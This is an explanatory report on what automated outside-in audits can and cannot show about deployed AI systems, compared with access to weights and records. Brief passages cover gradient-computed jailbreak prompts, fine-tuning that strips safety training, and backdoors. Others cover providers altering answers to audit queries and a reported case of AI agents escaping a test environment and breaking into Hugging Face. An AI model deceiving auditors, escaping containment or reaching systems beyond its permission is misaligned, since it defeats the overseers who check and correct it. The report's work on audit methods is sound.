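# What automated outside-in audits can and cannot establish about deployed AI systems

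## What an outside-in audit is

An AI audit systematically checks an AI system, or the people who build and run it, against criteria chosen beforehand, which may come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own promises. Regulators, hired firms, academic researchers, journalists and non-profits all carry out such audits. In an outside-in audit, the auditor works without the company's help and uses only what is open to an ordinary user, a visitor or a crawler, which is a program that automatically visits many web pages or apps and records what they show and do. This limits the evidence to public pages, the app itself, the system's answers and any documents the company has published.

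The legal duties at issue fall into five kinds. Notice duties require a company to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Marking duties require the maker of a generative system to put a machine-readable signal, such as a watermark, in its output. Publication duties call for a public document, such as the bias-audit summary that New York City requires from employers who use automated hiring tools. Process duties call for work inside the company, such as a risk assessment before release. Limits on behaviour forbid certain outputs or effects, such as discrimination.

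### One chatbot, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether companies tell website visitors that the chat window leads to an AI, as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required of most such systems since August 2026. The auditor's crawler first has to find the chatbots. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) picked 17 chatbot plugins (ready-made components that a site owner can install), identified the code each one leaves in a page, and searched for that code in an archive covering 38.3 million web domains. They found 10,417 sites using these plugins.

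A site with a trace of a chatbot in its code may not have a working chatbot. When Kaya and colleagues opened 200 of these sites by hand, 195 were still online, 180 still contained the trace, 162 showed a chat window and only 125 had a chatbot that answered. Some of the chatbots that didn't answer had run out of credit with OpenAI. An auditor who counted every trace without a notice as a breach would therefore accuse many sites that had no working chatbot.

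The notice must appear no later than the first interaction, so the crawler has to open the page in a real browser, wait for the chat window to load, click on it, and save the text and a screenshot before typing anything. It then compares the text with the legal standard. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a plain banner stating that the user is interacting with an AI system is enough, but a vague label like "assistant" or a sentence that appears only in the terms and conditions is not. Text matching handles these clear cases well enough, but a person needs to read borderline wording.

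The crawler can also type a question, such as "Am I talking to a person?", because the Commission expects the system to disclose that it is an AI when a user asks.

An outside-in audit produces a dated record, for example that no notice appeared before the first message on a given day, from a given location and in a given browser. A human visitor might not have seen the same thing. *Beyond the Landing Page* (Sakib, Akram and colleagues, 2026) compared the tracking companies that crawlers and 26 human participants encountered on the same web pages. Conventional crawlers found 58–68% of the companies that the participants encountered. Crawlers steered by a language model found 82–87%, but about half of what they recorded was absent from the participants' visits. These percentages don't apply to chat notices, but audits of notices probably face the same difficulty, because what a page loads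 can depend on the browser and on what the visitor clicks.

### Levels of access

Until it typed a question, the crawler worked from public pages. An auditor can use such pages to read notices and policies, check whether a required document exists, and compare a company's statements with one another.

Typing a question into a system uses black-box access, which is the ability to send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. An auditor with this access can run prepared test questions, compare how the system answers different groups of people, or try by hand to provoke forbidden output. White-box access lets the auditor inspect or run the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and inspect its internal computations. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), auditors can then use the model's internals to calculate which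 inputs will make it fail, study the mechanisms behind a behaviour, and train the model further to bring out dormant abilities. The paper uses the term grey-box access for a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words.

Records access covers training data, code, internal tests and documents about how a company built and uses a system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also includes system logs and the dashboards staff use to monitor a model in production. For the chatbot question, records would be far more useful than weights. They could show whether the bot runs on a language model or a list of canned replies, how many visitors were shown the notice, and whether someone decided to remove it.

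A higher level of access does not necessarily include the levels below it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on choices made later in development. Someone who had the complete training files but could not query the finished system would struggle to predict what it does. They conclude that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, and that some questions require more access.

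The level of access depends on who the auditor is. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), users, civil society and outside researchers typically have black-box access, regulators have grey-box or white-box access, and only a company's own teams routinely see everything. How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits with varying depths of access, numbers of queries and sizes of the auditor's own analysis model. More queries and more compute helped more than deeper access when estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access to the model's internals was decisive for catching a developer who had reported the model's response to a different input.

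### Four claims an audit can make

Auditors may claim that a system broke a rule once, that a certain share of systems break it, that a system never breaks it, or that a company followed a required process. Each claim requires different evidence.

One reliable observation can prove that a system broke a rule, but only if a single event can break that rule. If the rule is that no chatbot may pass itself off as human, a reliable record of a chatbot doing so proves a breach, however many honest conversations it has had elsewhere. A rule against unequal treatment, however, is often about averages. Goyal and colleagues, for example, measured the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, which no single query can reveal.

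A claim that a system never does something covers every input it could receive, including those nobody has tried. Casper and colleagues argue that an AI system has too many possible inputs for an auditor to understand it completely from inputs and outputs alone. Ordinary test sets may also miss the failures that matter, such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

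More testing lets an auditor rule out lower failure rates, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. Suppose a chatbot falsely claims to be human in a fraction *p* of its conversations, and an auditor samples *n* conversations independently. The chance of seeing no false claims is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if 3,000 conversations contain no false claims, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above roughly one in a thousand. On a service with a million conversations a day, a rate just below that limit would still produce nearly a thousand false claims daily. This calculation is valid only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the system behaves the same way in both.

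An auditor might be able to test everything a menu-driven bot with forty fixed replies can say, but an outsider would have to trust that the list of forty was complete and that the company would not change it next week.

Cen and Alur describe the same asymmetry in statistical terms. They define a function *g* that measures how far a system *f* exceeds a legal limit, so the system complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. If the auditor presumes compliance, evidence can overturn that presumption but can never confirm it with statistical significance. They note that a regulator could instead presume non-compliance and make the company prove that it complies. This helps when a rule limits the rate of failures, since the 3,000 clean conversations are significant evidence against a failure rate above one in a thousand. It helps little when a rule forbids any failure, because no finite sample can exclude a very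 small but nonzero failure rate.

Claims about process are also hard to check, because a chatbot's answers may be the same whether its maker carried out a careful risk assessment or skipped it. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box audits cannot establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. An outsider can sometimes show that a required report is missing from a company's website, which may breach a duty to publish, but a published report does not prove that the work it describes took place.

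### Precision, recall and prevalence

To claim that some share of systems breaks a rule, an auditor needs a representative sample of systems and an estimate of how often the crawler errs. Readers usually want to know the prevalence, which is the share of all audited cases that are real violations. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, and recall is the share of real violations that the audit flags.

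In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) used a tool to find cookie banners without a "reject" button. The tool has a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 65.2%. Suppose a crawler with about the same error rates examines 1,000 chatbots, of which 200 really lack a notice.

| | Notice really missing | Notice present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 130 | 12 | 142 |
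| Not flagged | 70 | 788 | 858 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is 130 out of 142, or 91.5%, and recall is 130 out of 200, or 65%. Prevalence is 20%, but the crawler flagged only 14.2% of the chatbots, so an auditor who published the raw count would understate the problem. Dimova and colleagues describe their own results as a lower bound for this reason. An auditor who knows the precision and recall can correct the figure by multiplying the flagged share by precision and dividing by recall, which here gives 20%.

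Precision depends on prevalence. If only 20 chatbots in 1,000 lack a notice, the same crawler still catches 65% of them, or 13, and still wrongly flags 1.5% of the compliant ones, or about 15. Its precision drops to 46%, meaning more than half of its flags are false. An error rate measured on one group of websites can therefore be badly misleading for another, and the share of false flags grows as more companies comply.

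Measuring these rates requires hand checks of both flagged and unflagged cases. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a crawl for the technical interfaces through which websites pass on visitors' privacy choices. The researchers revisited 100 randomly chosen sites where the crawler had found an interface and confirmed all 100. They also revisited 50 sites where it had found none and discovered no misses. That is a good result, but by the arithmetic above, the crawler could still have missed an interface on nearly 6% of the unflagged sites, which could be many sites in a crawl of 41,034 addresses.

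The choice of sites to check by hand also matters. *An Empirical Assessment of Security and Privacy Risks of Web based-Chatbots* (2022) reports finding 13,515 chatbot sites among the million most popular, with 100% accuracy after some tuning. That accuracy figure comes from a hand check of the 100 highest-ranked sites, which are not typical of the rest of the million. Kaya and colleagues chose their 200 sites at random, which is a large part of why their less favorable results are more useful.

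### Finding and violation

Even a perfectly accurate crawler can show only technical facts, such as that a notice did not appear or a button was missing. Whether those facts amount to a violation is a legal question that also depends on whether the rule covers the system, whether an exemption applies and, under some laws, what the company intended.

An outside-in audit can show that a chatbot gives no AI notice without showing whether the law requires one. *Examining Transparency Requirements for AI-Based Chatbots and Websites* (Vesala, Rauti and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 chatbots on the websites of Finland's public health and social care regions, shortly before the EU transparency duty took effect. Only one introduced itself as AI-powered, and the researchers were unsure whether even that greeting was clear enough. Of the 11 that gave no notice, ten behaved like simple rule-based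 programs, and the Commission's guidelines place simple rule-based replies outside the Act's definition of an AI system. The other one clearly seemed to use generative AI, as did the chatbot with the greeting. But some of the ten ran on products whose vendors advertise AI features, so their behaviour was not conclusive, and the researchers could not definitively determine which chatbots the duty would cover. It was also unclear who would be responsible for complying. The duty falls on the provider, which might be the software vendor or, if it had customised the product enough, the health region, and the researchers did not find it feasible to check for customisation from outside.

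Exemptions raise a similar problem. The EU duty does not apply where it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. The European Commission reads this exemption narrowly, but accepts it for cases such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers. When a crawler reaches the login page of such a tool, the auditor has no direct way of knowing who the customers are.

A crawler cannot record intent. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes an undisclosed bot unlawful only if the person using it intends to mislead others about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. The same screenshot could therefore show either a violation or an innocent oversight. Under the EU rule, a missing notice can be a breach even without intent to deceive, although the authorities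 may consider negligence or intent when they set the fine.

Auditors can limit how much their findings depend on subjective legal judgment by choosing what they test. Dimova and colleagues left out every criterion that required such judgment, including some on which national regulators disagree, and tested only features that a machine can detect and that authorities interpret consistently. They also described the breaches of EU cookie rules they found as potential, because their archived pages came from visits made in the United States.

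## The case for checking from outside first

An outside-in audit can begin without anyone's permission, and the company has no say in the questions. Inside access usually comes with conditions. In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the only outside investigation that followed, described by Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working through seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Inside access still matters, since a crawler could not have answered those seven questions, but these conditions are a reason to find out as much as possible before having to ask for it.

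Companies can shape the evidence even when a law requires the audit. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools rely mainly on historical data that employers collect while using the tools. The city's rules don't fix the period the data must cover, and they allow data to be left out as long as the public is told. Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor presumes compliance, an employer has good reason to hand over as little data as possible, because a small sample rarely proves otherwise.

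Sometimes a company doesn't know who is collecting data through its own website. In an interview in *Tracking cookies*, published by the Dutch domain registry SIDN, Lars de Bie says that hundreds of outside firms may be collecting data through a single website. In larger organisations, one department may install a marketing tool without telling the team that manages the cookie banner. That team would then have inaccurate records without knowing it, but a crawler could still detect the tool.

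### Why the working system comes first

Cen and Alur (2024) argue that audits need at least black-box access because the same training data can produce many different models. They make the same point about the training procedure and about the model's architecture without its weights, so only the trained model gives direct evidence about the system people will use. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, which can be informative even if nobody inspects the engine.

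They also list practical advantages: the company reveals little of its technology or its users' data, the auditor can test situations that haven't yet arisen, and the same test works on systems built in different ways, even after a developer changes the architecture. The last advantage matters most to anyone who wants to compare thousands of companies.

However, the argument is about how much access auditors should be granted, and ordinary users often have less. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but a job applicant can't run a thousand invented CVs through an employer's screening tool. Cen and Alur's reasoning therefore supports outside-in audits only where the public can query the system.

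Cen and Alur's most vulnerable claim is that a black-box audit's results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. They contrast this with human recruiters, who could misreport whom they would hire. But a provider that recognises the auditor's queries can change the answers, and Cen and Alur left manipulation to future work. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) warns that a few altered answers may be enough to hide unfairness. For example, if an audit sends 500 queries for each of two groups, and unaltered answers would show a gap of 15 percentage points where the limit is 10, the provider can pass by flipping 25 of the 1,000 answers.

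Cen has since tested the access question herself, in a paper with Goyal and colleagues. In their simulations, an auditor who saw only a classifier's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at spotting swapped answers, however many queries the auditor made. Outside checks did better at estimating fairness gaps. When the answers were honest, access to the model's internals reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points, while more queries reduced it by 4 to 10, provided the auditor's own analysis model was reasonably large.

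### Six years of cookie banners

The best demonstration of outside checking at scale is a study of cookie banners. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, refusing tracking cookies must be as easy as accepting them. Dimova and colleagues, one of whom works for the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, studied how banners changed between September 2018 and September 2024. They used copies of web pages that two public archives had already saved.

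For each of 30 European countries, the researchers took popular websites with that country's domain ending, kept those with archived copies for the whole period, and drew up to 500 at random. This gave them 11,364 sites, each at 25 points in time. HTTPArchive records the files that a browser exchanges with a site when it loads a page, but some of those files are missing or cut short, so the researchers filled what gaps they could from the Wayback Machine. They then loaded each address in a browser through a proxy, a program that intercepted every request and answered it with the archived file. If neither archive had the file, the proxy returned an empty response, so the browser never contacted the live web. Replaying 500 sites at one date took about 36 hours, and 97.66% of the 284,100 attempted replays succeeded.

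Their tool extends the one by Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024). It looked for a banner, translated its text and classified its buttons. In the best-known result, the share of sites offering a "reject" option rose from 2.94% to 30.66%, or from 73 to 760 of the 2,479 sites on which the tool found a banner throughout the period. Much of the change came in two bursts, during 2022 and between December 2023 and September 2024.

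No single company's records could have produced this history, and the researchers didn't have to plan it in 2018. AI auditors can use only part of the method. An archive can preserve the files behind a banner or a chatbot notice, but a language model's replies come from a live server, so the archive can't show how the model would have answered questions nobody asked at the time. Anyone who wants a six-year record of what AI systems tell their users will have to start collecting it now.

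### What the missed banners do to the trend

Dimova and colleagues checked 500 websites by hand and found that the automated method had captured only 53.2% of the banners. They also compared the detected banners with traces of known consent platforms, the companies that supply ready-made banners. By that measure, the share of missed banners rose from 41.49% in 2018 to 49.59% in 2024. Some banners were missed because the archive is in the US. In a test on 500 live sites, crawls from an EU address found 73.72% of the banners, while crawls from a US address found 64.96%.

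A tool that misses half the banners can't count them accurately, but it can still get a percentage right. Suppose 20 of 100 banners have a reject button. A tool that catches 60% of each kind will find 12 with the button and 48 without, which is still 20%. The percentage stays correct even if the tool gets worse over the years, as long as it gets worse equally for both kinds. But if it still catches 60% of the banners with a reject button and only 30% of those without, it will find 12 and 24, and the share will appear to have risen to 33% although no website has changed anything.

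Dimova and colleagues largely avoided this problem by following the same 2,479 sites throughout, so the rise from 73 to 760 can't come from different sites entering the sample. For the rise to be an artifact, the tool would have had to miss the reject buttons on hundreds of older banners that it did detect. It may have missed some, but probably not nearly that many.

Following the same sites over time risks studying an atypical group. A site that replaced a simple banner with one the archive couldn't replay would have dropped out of the group. The archive often missed files from consent platforms, and the share of all sites using those platforms grew from 11.60% to 40.29% over the six years. In 2024, about half of the banners from two of the largest platforms had a reject option, compared with 26.69% of banners made without a platform. So the group probably lost some of its more compliant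 members, which would make the 30.66% figure too low. The researchers reply that the missed banners came from many different suppliers. This is reassuring, but the archive may still have missed banners with a reject button more often than the rest.

A live crawl from the same summer suggests that Dimova and colleagues' figure was indeed too low. For *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) collected data from 254,148 websites in 31 countries in August and September 2024, and found a reject option on the first screen of 45% of banners. Dimova and colleagues' figure was lower even though they counted reject options on any screen. The samples differ, so part of the gap may be real. The two studies still agree closely on which countries do well. Across the 23 countries for which both give usable figures, the correlation is about 0.9, with Denmark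 first in both and Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovenia near the bottom. The archive method therefore seems good enough for showing the direction of change and comparing countries, but poor for estimating how many sites comply.

### Whether enforcement caused the rise

Dimova and colleagues measured regulators' activity by counting 287 cookie cases in a public database run by noyb, a privacy non-profit. They also recorded which countries had published guidance on banners. Countries with more cases tended to have more reject buttons (*r* = 0.42), and the link with guidance was stronger (*r* = 0.62). Based on the squares of these correlations, cases could statistically account for about 18% of the variation between countries, and guidance for about 38%. With only 23 countries, the correlation with cases barely passes the usual test of significance (*p* = 0.046).

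Spain and Slovakia are notable exceptions. Spain had 74 cases and Slovakia had no cases or guidance, yet in 2024 about 43% of banners in each country had a reject option. A country whose public cares about privacy may have both a busy regulator and careful website owners, even if neither influences the other. Enforcement in one country can also affect banners in others. After the CNIL fined Google at the end of 2021 for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, Google changed its banners across the EU. Slovak sites may also have learned from French fines, in which case comparing countries would understate the fines' effect.

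The timing in France is more persuasive. By March 2022, 16.08% more French sites in the sample had become compliant, and a further 21.69% followed by September. Nothing similar happened after the CNIL issued its recommendations or when its grace period ended in March 2021. But reject buttons were also spreading elsewhere in 2022, and the French figures alone can't separate the effect of the fine from other causes.

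In a single crawl, however, Nouwens and colleagues found no effect of past fines, and guidance went with a rise in compliance of only 2.8 percentage points. Their standard required more than a reject button, and only 15% of banners met it. The choice of consent platform explained 17.8% of the variation between sites. They caution that records of fines are incomplete and that their result doesn't prove fines ineffective. Dimova and colleagues, by contrast, credit website owners with most of the improvement, because banners with and without a platform improved at similar times. Both findings could be right, since a platform's default settings may determine how compliant a site is at first, while pressure on owners may determine when it changes.

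A better test would be for a regulator to take a list of offending sites, warn half of them, chosen at random, and crawl them all again a few months later. The difference between the two halves would estimate the effect of a warning. noyb came close to this in May 2021, when it sent complaints to more than 500 sites using the platform OneTrust. By August, 42% of them had fixed their problems, but without a comparable group that received no complaint, we can't tell how many would have done so anyway.

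### Crawling to choose whom to inspect

In a more modest version of the view, a person looks into each site a crawler flags and decides whether there is a violation. Regulators already work roughly this way. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA intensifies cookie enforcement*, the Dutch data protection regulator monitors about 10,000 websites a year and intends to warn 500 organisations annually. Another law firm, CMS, reports that the regulator has warned more than 200 websites about misleading banners and that about three quarters then changed them. The UK data regulator checked the country's most used websites and reports that the vast majority now comply with the rules on advertising cookies (ICO, 2025).

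Used this way, an imperfect crawler can still save a lot of work. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 chatbots lack a notice. If inspectors open the 142 that the crawler flagged, they will find 130 real cases, whereas they should expect about 28 if they open 142 at random. The inspectors can also discard the 12 false alarms before anyone receives a warning letter. They will not see the 70 cases the crawler missed, and if those share a particular design, companies that use it could escape inspection for years. Regulators can guard against this by also inspecting a random sample of the sites that the crawler passed.

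A harder problem is that crawling may draw enforcement towards whatever is easy to see. Nouwens and colleagues note that regulators have used studies of banners to set priorities, and that some are accused of caring more about banner design than about the tracking behind the banners. Klonick (2025) argues in *Ban Cookie Banners* that banners do nothing to prevent surveillance and make it seem normal. Even Dimova and colleagues, who measured the spread of reject buttons, note that websites often ignore the choices people make with them.

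Better crawlers would meet part of this objection. The ICO, for example, checked whether sites stored advertising cookies before visitors had a chance to choose, which is better evidence about tracking than the presence of a button. But a crawler cannot follow data once it reaches a company's servers. In August 2025 a breach at the Dutch laboratory Clinical Diagnostics affected more than 941,000 participants in a national health screening programme. According to CMS, the regulator received about 600 complaints, tips and calls about the breach and began intensive supervision. A crawl of cookie banners would have revealed nothing about that case, so a regulator that relies on crawlers still needs to keep inspectors available to respond to reports from the public.

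## The case for access to weights, records and training data

Just as a crawler could not have followed personal data into the Dutch laboratory's servers, someone who types questions into a chatbot cannot see what happens between the question and the answer. Casper and colleagues started from this limit when they made the first full argument for inside access. In early 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading models consisted mainly of querying them. Casper and colleagues feared that query-only audits would become the legal standard, which companies were already lobbying for. In 2021, while the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google told it that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

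Casper and colleagues concluded that an audit report should state what access the auditor had, since a clean result is hard to interpret without that information. They also concluded that auditors need more access when a system calls for closer scrutiny, and added that a weak audit can do harm by reassuring regulators who would otherwise have kept looking. The first conclusion is hard to dispute. The argument for giving auditors more access depends on whether they are seeking weights or records.

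### What access to the model adds

An outside auditor looking for a prompt that makes a chatbot give advice it should refuse has to guess at wordings and test them. With the weights, the auditor can compute gradients, which show how the output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly, and use them to change the input to make failure more likely. This works best on images, because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. For language models, auditors use gradients to choose which words to swap. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them.

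Outsiders can get some of the benefits of access to weights by using open models. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an openly available model and then trying them on the closed ones. When such an attack fails, though, the auditor doesn't know whether the closed model is safer or merely different from the open one.

Even partial access can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to its next words can estimate its behaviour directly. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question once in a thousand times. An auditor who can only collect answers needs about 10,000 of them to estimate that rate with a standard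 error of roughly a third of the rate, while an auditor who can read the probabilities needs only one query.

An auditor with the weights can also alter the model's internal state directly. According to Casper and colleagues, this makes some failures, including backdoors, easier to find, and a model that withstands it gives stronger assurance than one that has only withstood bad prompts. But a failure found this way doesn't prove that a user could cause it, because there may be no real input that produces the altered state.

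Studying a model's internal computations could in principle provide evidence that something will not happen, which is where queries are weakest. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. If a separate classifier could not predict from the model's internal activity whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence of even-handedness than many even-handed answers. The example is probably too optimistic. A capable model will almost certainly encode what the user has just told it, so the classifier will usually succeed, and the auditor will then have to show that the model does not use that information. Casper and colleagues called these methods imperfect and described thorough analysis of large models as an open problem.

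Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further, can reveal abilities that the developer has suppressed. Researchers have undone a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and an ability that returns after so little training was probably there all along. This matters a great deal if customers can fine-tune the model or if its weights might leak. Otherwise, the test reveals little about what today's users will encounter.

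When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request before it reached the model. An auditor with inside access can test the model and the filter separately, which matters if the company later changes the filter or sells the model without it.

### What records add

Records can reveal problems that don't show up in a model's answers. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. A model trained on that material might never reproduce it in a test. Records can also help an auditor decide what to test. If they show that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training data, the auditor can test for the biases that group was likely to pass on. An auditor who knows what the company's own tests found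 doesn't need to repeat them and can ask what the company did about the results.

Companies can disclose such records in more or less detail. For internal tests, Charnock and colleagues put yes-or-no statements at the low end and full reports and transcripts at the high end. As an example of the low end, they mention that OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Full reports and transcripts would let an outside evaluator see whether a model scored low on a dangerous task because it was weak or because the company tested it half-heartedly.

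The obvious weakness of records is that the company writes them. They can be wrong even when nobody is dishonest, as with the cookie teams that didn't know what another department had installed. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance and considers the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. For now, an auditor with inside access still takes a good deal on trust, and should compare the records with what the deployed system does.

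### Duties that concern a process

Many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, concern how a company works. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, govern the data they train it on, keep logs, make human oversight possible and report serious incidents. If a chatbot harms a customer, an outsider may be able to establish what it said, but its answers won't show whether the company reported the incident to the authorities. The law regulates these processes with the aim of catching failures before they happen.

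In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) describe 43 automatic checks they built to run inside a company's own software pipeline. They tested the checks on a financial advice chatbot that answers 12,000 queries a day by looking up passages in 84,000 documents. The checks found the same eight problems as a manual expert audit.

An outsider could have detected parts of some of these problems. The company rebuilt its document collection every week, and over six weeks the share of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. An outsider who knew the right answers and asked the same questions each week could have noticed the rise, but could not have known that the company never reassessed the risk after a rebuild. Paul and Nandy count that failure as the breach. In another test, 8% of 200 attack prompts got the chatbot to give prohibited advice. Anyone with access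 to the chatbot could have tried those prompts, but only someone inside the company could have known that it had never run such a test.

Other problems were invisible from outside. A third of the 42,000 fine-tuning examples came from a contractor with no documented quality process. Staff reviewed 50 of the 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4%, which Paul and Nandy call far too few. The number of answers reviewed matters more than the percentage. If 5% of answers were bad, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them 92% of the time. If one answer in a thousand were bad, the same sample would miss the problem on 95% of days. The review was therefore reasonable for common faults but nearly useless for rare ones, and an outsider would not have known it existed.

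The example comes from a study of only two systems, and the breaches depend on Paul and Nandy's own reading of the law. It also shows that access to documents may not be enough. The company already had a standard fact sheet describing the chatbot, but it listed none of the eight problems, so the auditors had to examine logs and data and run their own tests. Even then, the automatic checks left out some duties, including quality management and registration, because Paul and Nandy regard these as organisational matters that a software pipeline can't verify.

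### What self-assessment tools cover

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) gives further, weaker evidence that process duties are hard to reduce to simple checks. It examines 12 self-assessment tools. A company describes its own AI system, and the tool reports which parts of the AI Act apply and sometimes how well the company complies. Eight of the tools are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse documents or model outputs.

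| Duty or rule | Checkers that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 10 |
| Classification as high-risk | 10 |
| Transparency, including chatbot notices | 9 |
| Risk management, data governance, human oversight | 5 each |
| Record-keeping | 4 |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | 3 |
| Registration | 3 |

"Cover" means only that a tool deals with the duty in some way. Tao and colleagues saw no tool that checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent before drawing a legal conclusion, so a company that misunderstood a question or gave a misleading answer would get a wrong result.

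Registration is at the bottom of the table even though most of the EU's database of high-risk systems will be open to the public, so the table doesn't rank what outsiders can check. Some of the decline also comes from what the tools are for, because a questionnaire that only classifies a system doesn't need to cover data governance. But the kind of tool matters too. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered risk management, data governance or human oversight, while both tools that analyse documents or outputs covered all three. Even people who know everything about their own company have to produce evidence that it meets these duties, because ticking boxes can't settle the question.

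### How the argument has changed since 2024

Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors of the 2024 paper, has since co-written two others that develop its argument. In the first, Charnock and colleagues drop the idea that every audit needs deep access. They suggest black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and would reserve the deepest access for cases such as a leap in model capabilities.

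This is a smaller concession to outside-in audits than it appears, because the black-box access that Charnock and colleagues describe begins before release and can include a version of the model without refusal training, its unedited reasoning, and the option to switch off safety filters. An ordinary user has none of these. They warn that an evaluator who can test only the released product may mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability, and may hit usage limits before collecting enough answers. That is a good objection when an audit is meant to find out what malicious people could do with the model, but an audit of what the public gets from a chatbot should leave the safeguards on because they are part of the system.

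Charnock and colleagues also treat time as a separate part of access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that the evaluators never saw.

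The second paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, moves the focus from the model to the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why this is needed, because it began in a test environment and outsiders had no public product to query beforehand.

Simulations by Goyal and colleagues are the main challenge to this reasoning, but they tested classifiers and do not affect the argument about process duties.

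### Leaks and dependent auditors

Supporters of inside access accept that it carries risks, the most serious of which is a leak. Anyone who stole the weights would have an expensive product, and either the weights or an auditor's notes on how to get past the safeguards could help people misuse it. Even partial access is risky, because the probabilities attached to a model's answers can reveal details of its architecture. Auditors who work for several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

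One remedy is to keep the weights on the company's servers and let auditors send in their tests. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors develop a test on a mock model they can access fully, and the company then runs it on the real one. It's hard to decide which requests to allow. Revealing a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, but some intermediate calculations that look innocuous could let an auditor reconstruct much more. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests, and acknowledge that designing an interface both flexible and secure is an unsolved problem.

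The alternative is for auditors to work in a secure room at the company. Nuclear inspectors also work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them from about 80 countries. Charnock and colleagues add precautions from other industries, such as escorts, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an auditor opens. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them. That may be true, but auditors would add to the risk that employees already pose.

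An auditor's financial dependence on the company it audits is harder to fix. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop around, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body to supervise auditors. On who should pay auditors, it only calls for urgent work on alternatives.

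### What regulators can demand

Regulators avoid part of this problem because they don't need the company's agreement. The AI Act gives them three main sets of powers over AI providers.

| Authority | Systems covered | What it can demand | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, part of the European Commission | General-purpose AI models | Documents, then access to the model | Since 2 August 2026 |
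| AI Office | Most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines | Records, entry to premises, answers from staff, access to the system | Since 2 August 2026 |
| National authorities | Other high-risk systems | Documents and datasets; source code as a last resort | Duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

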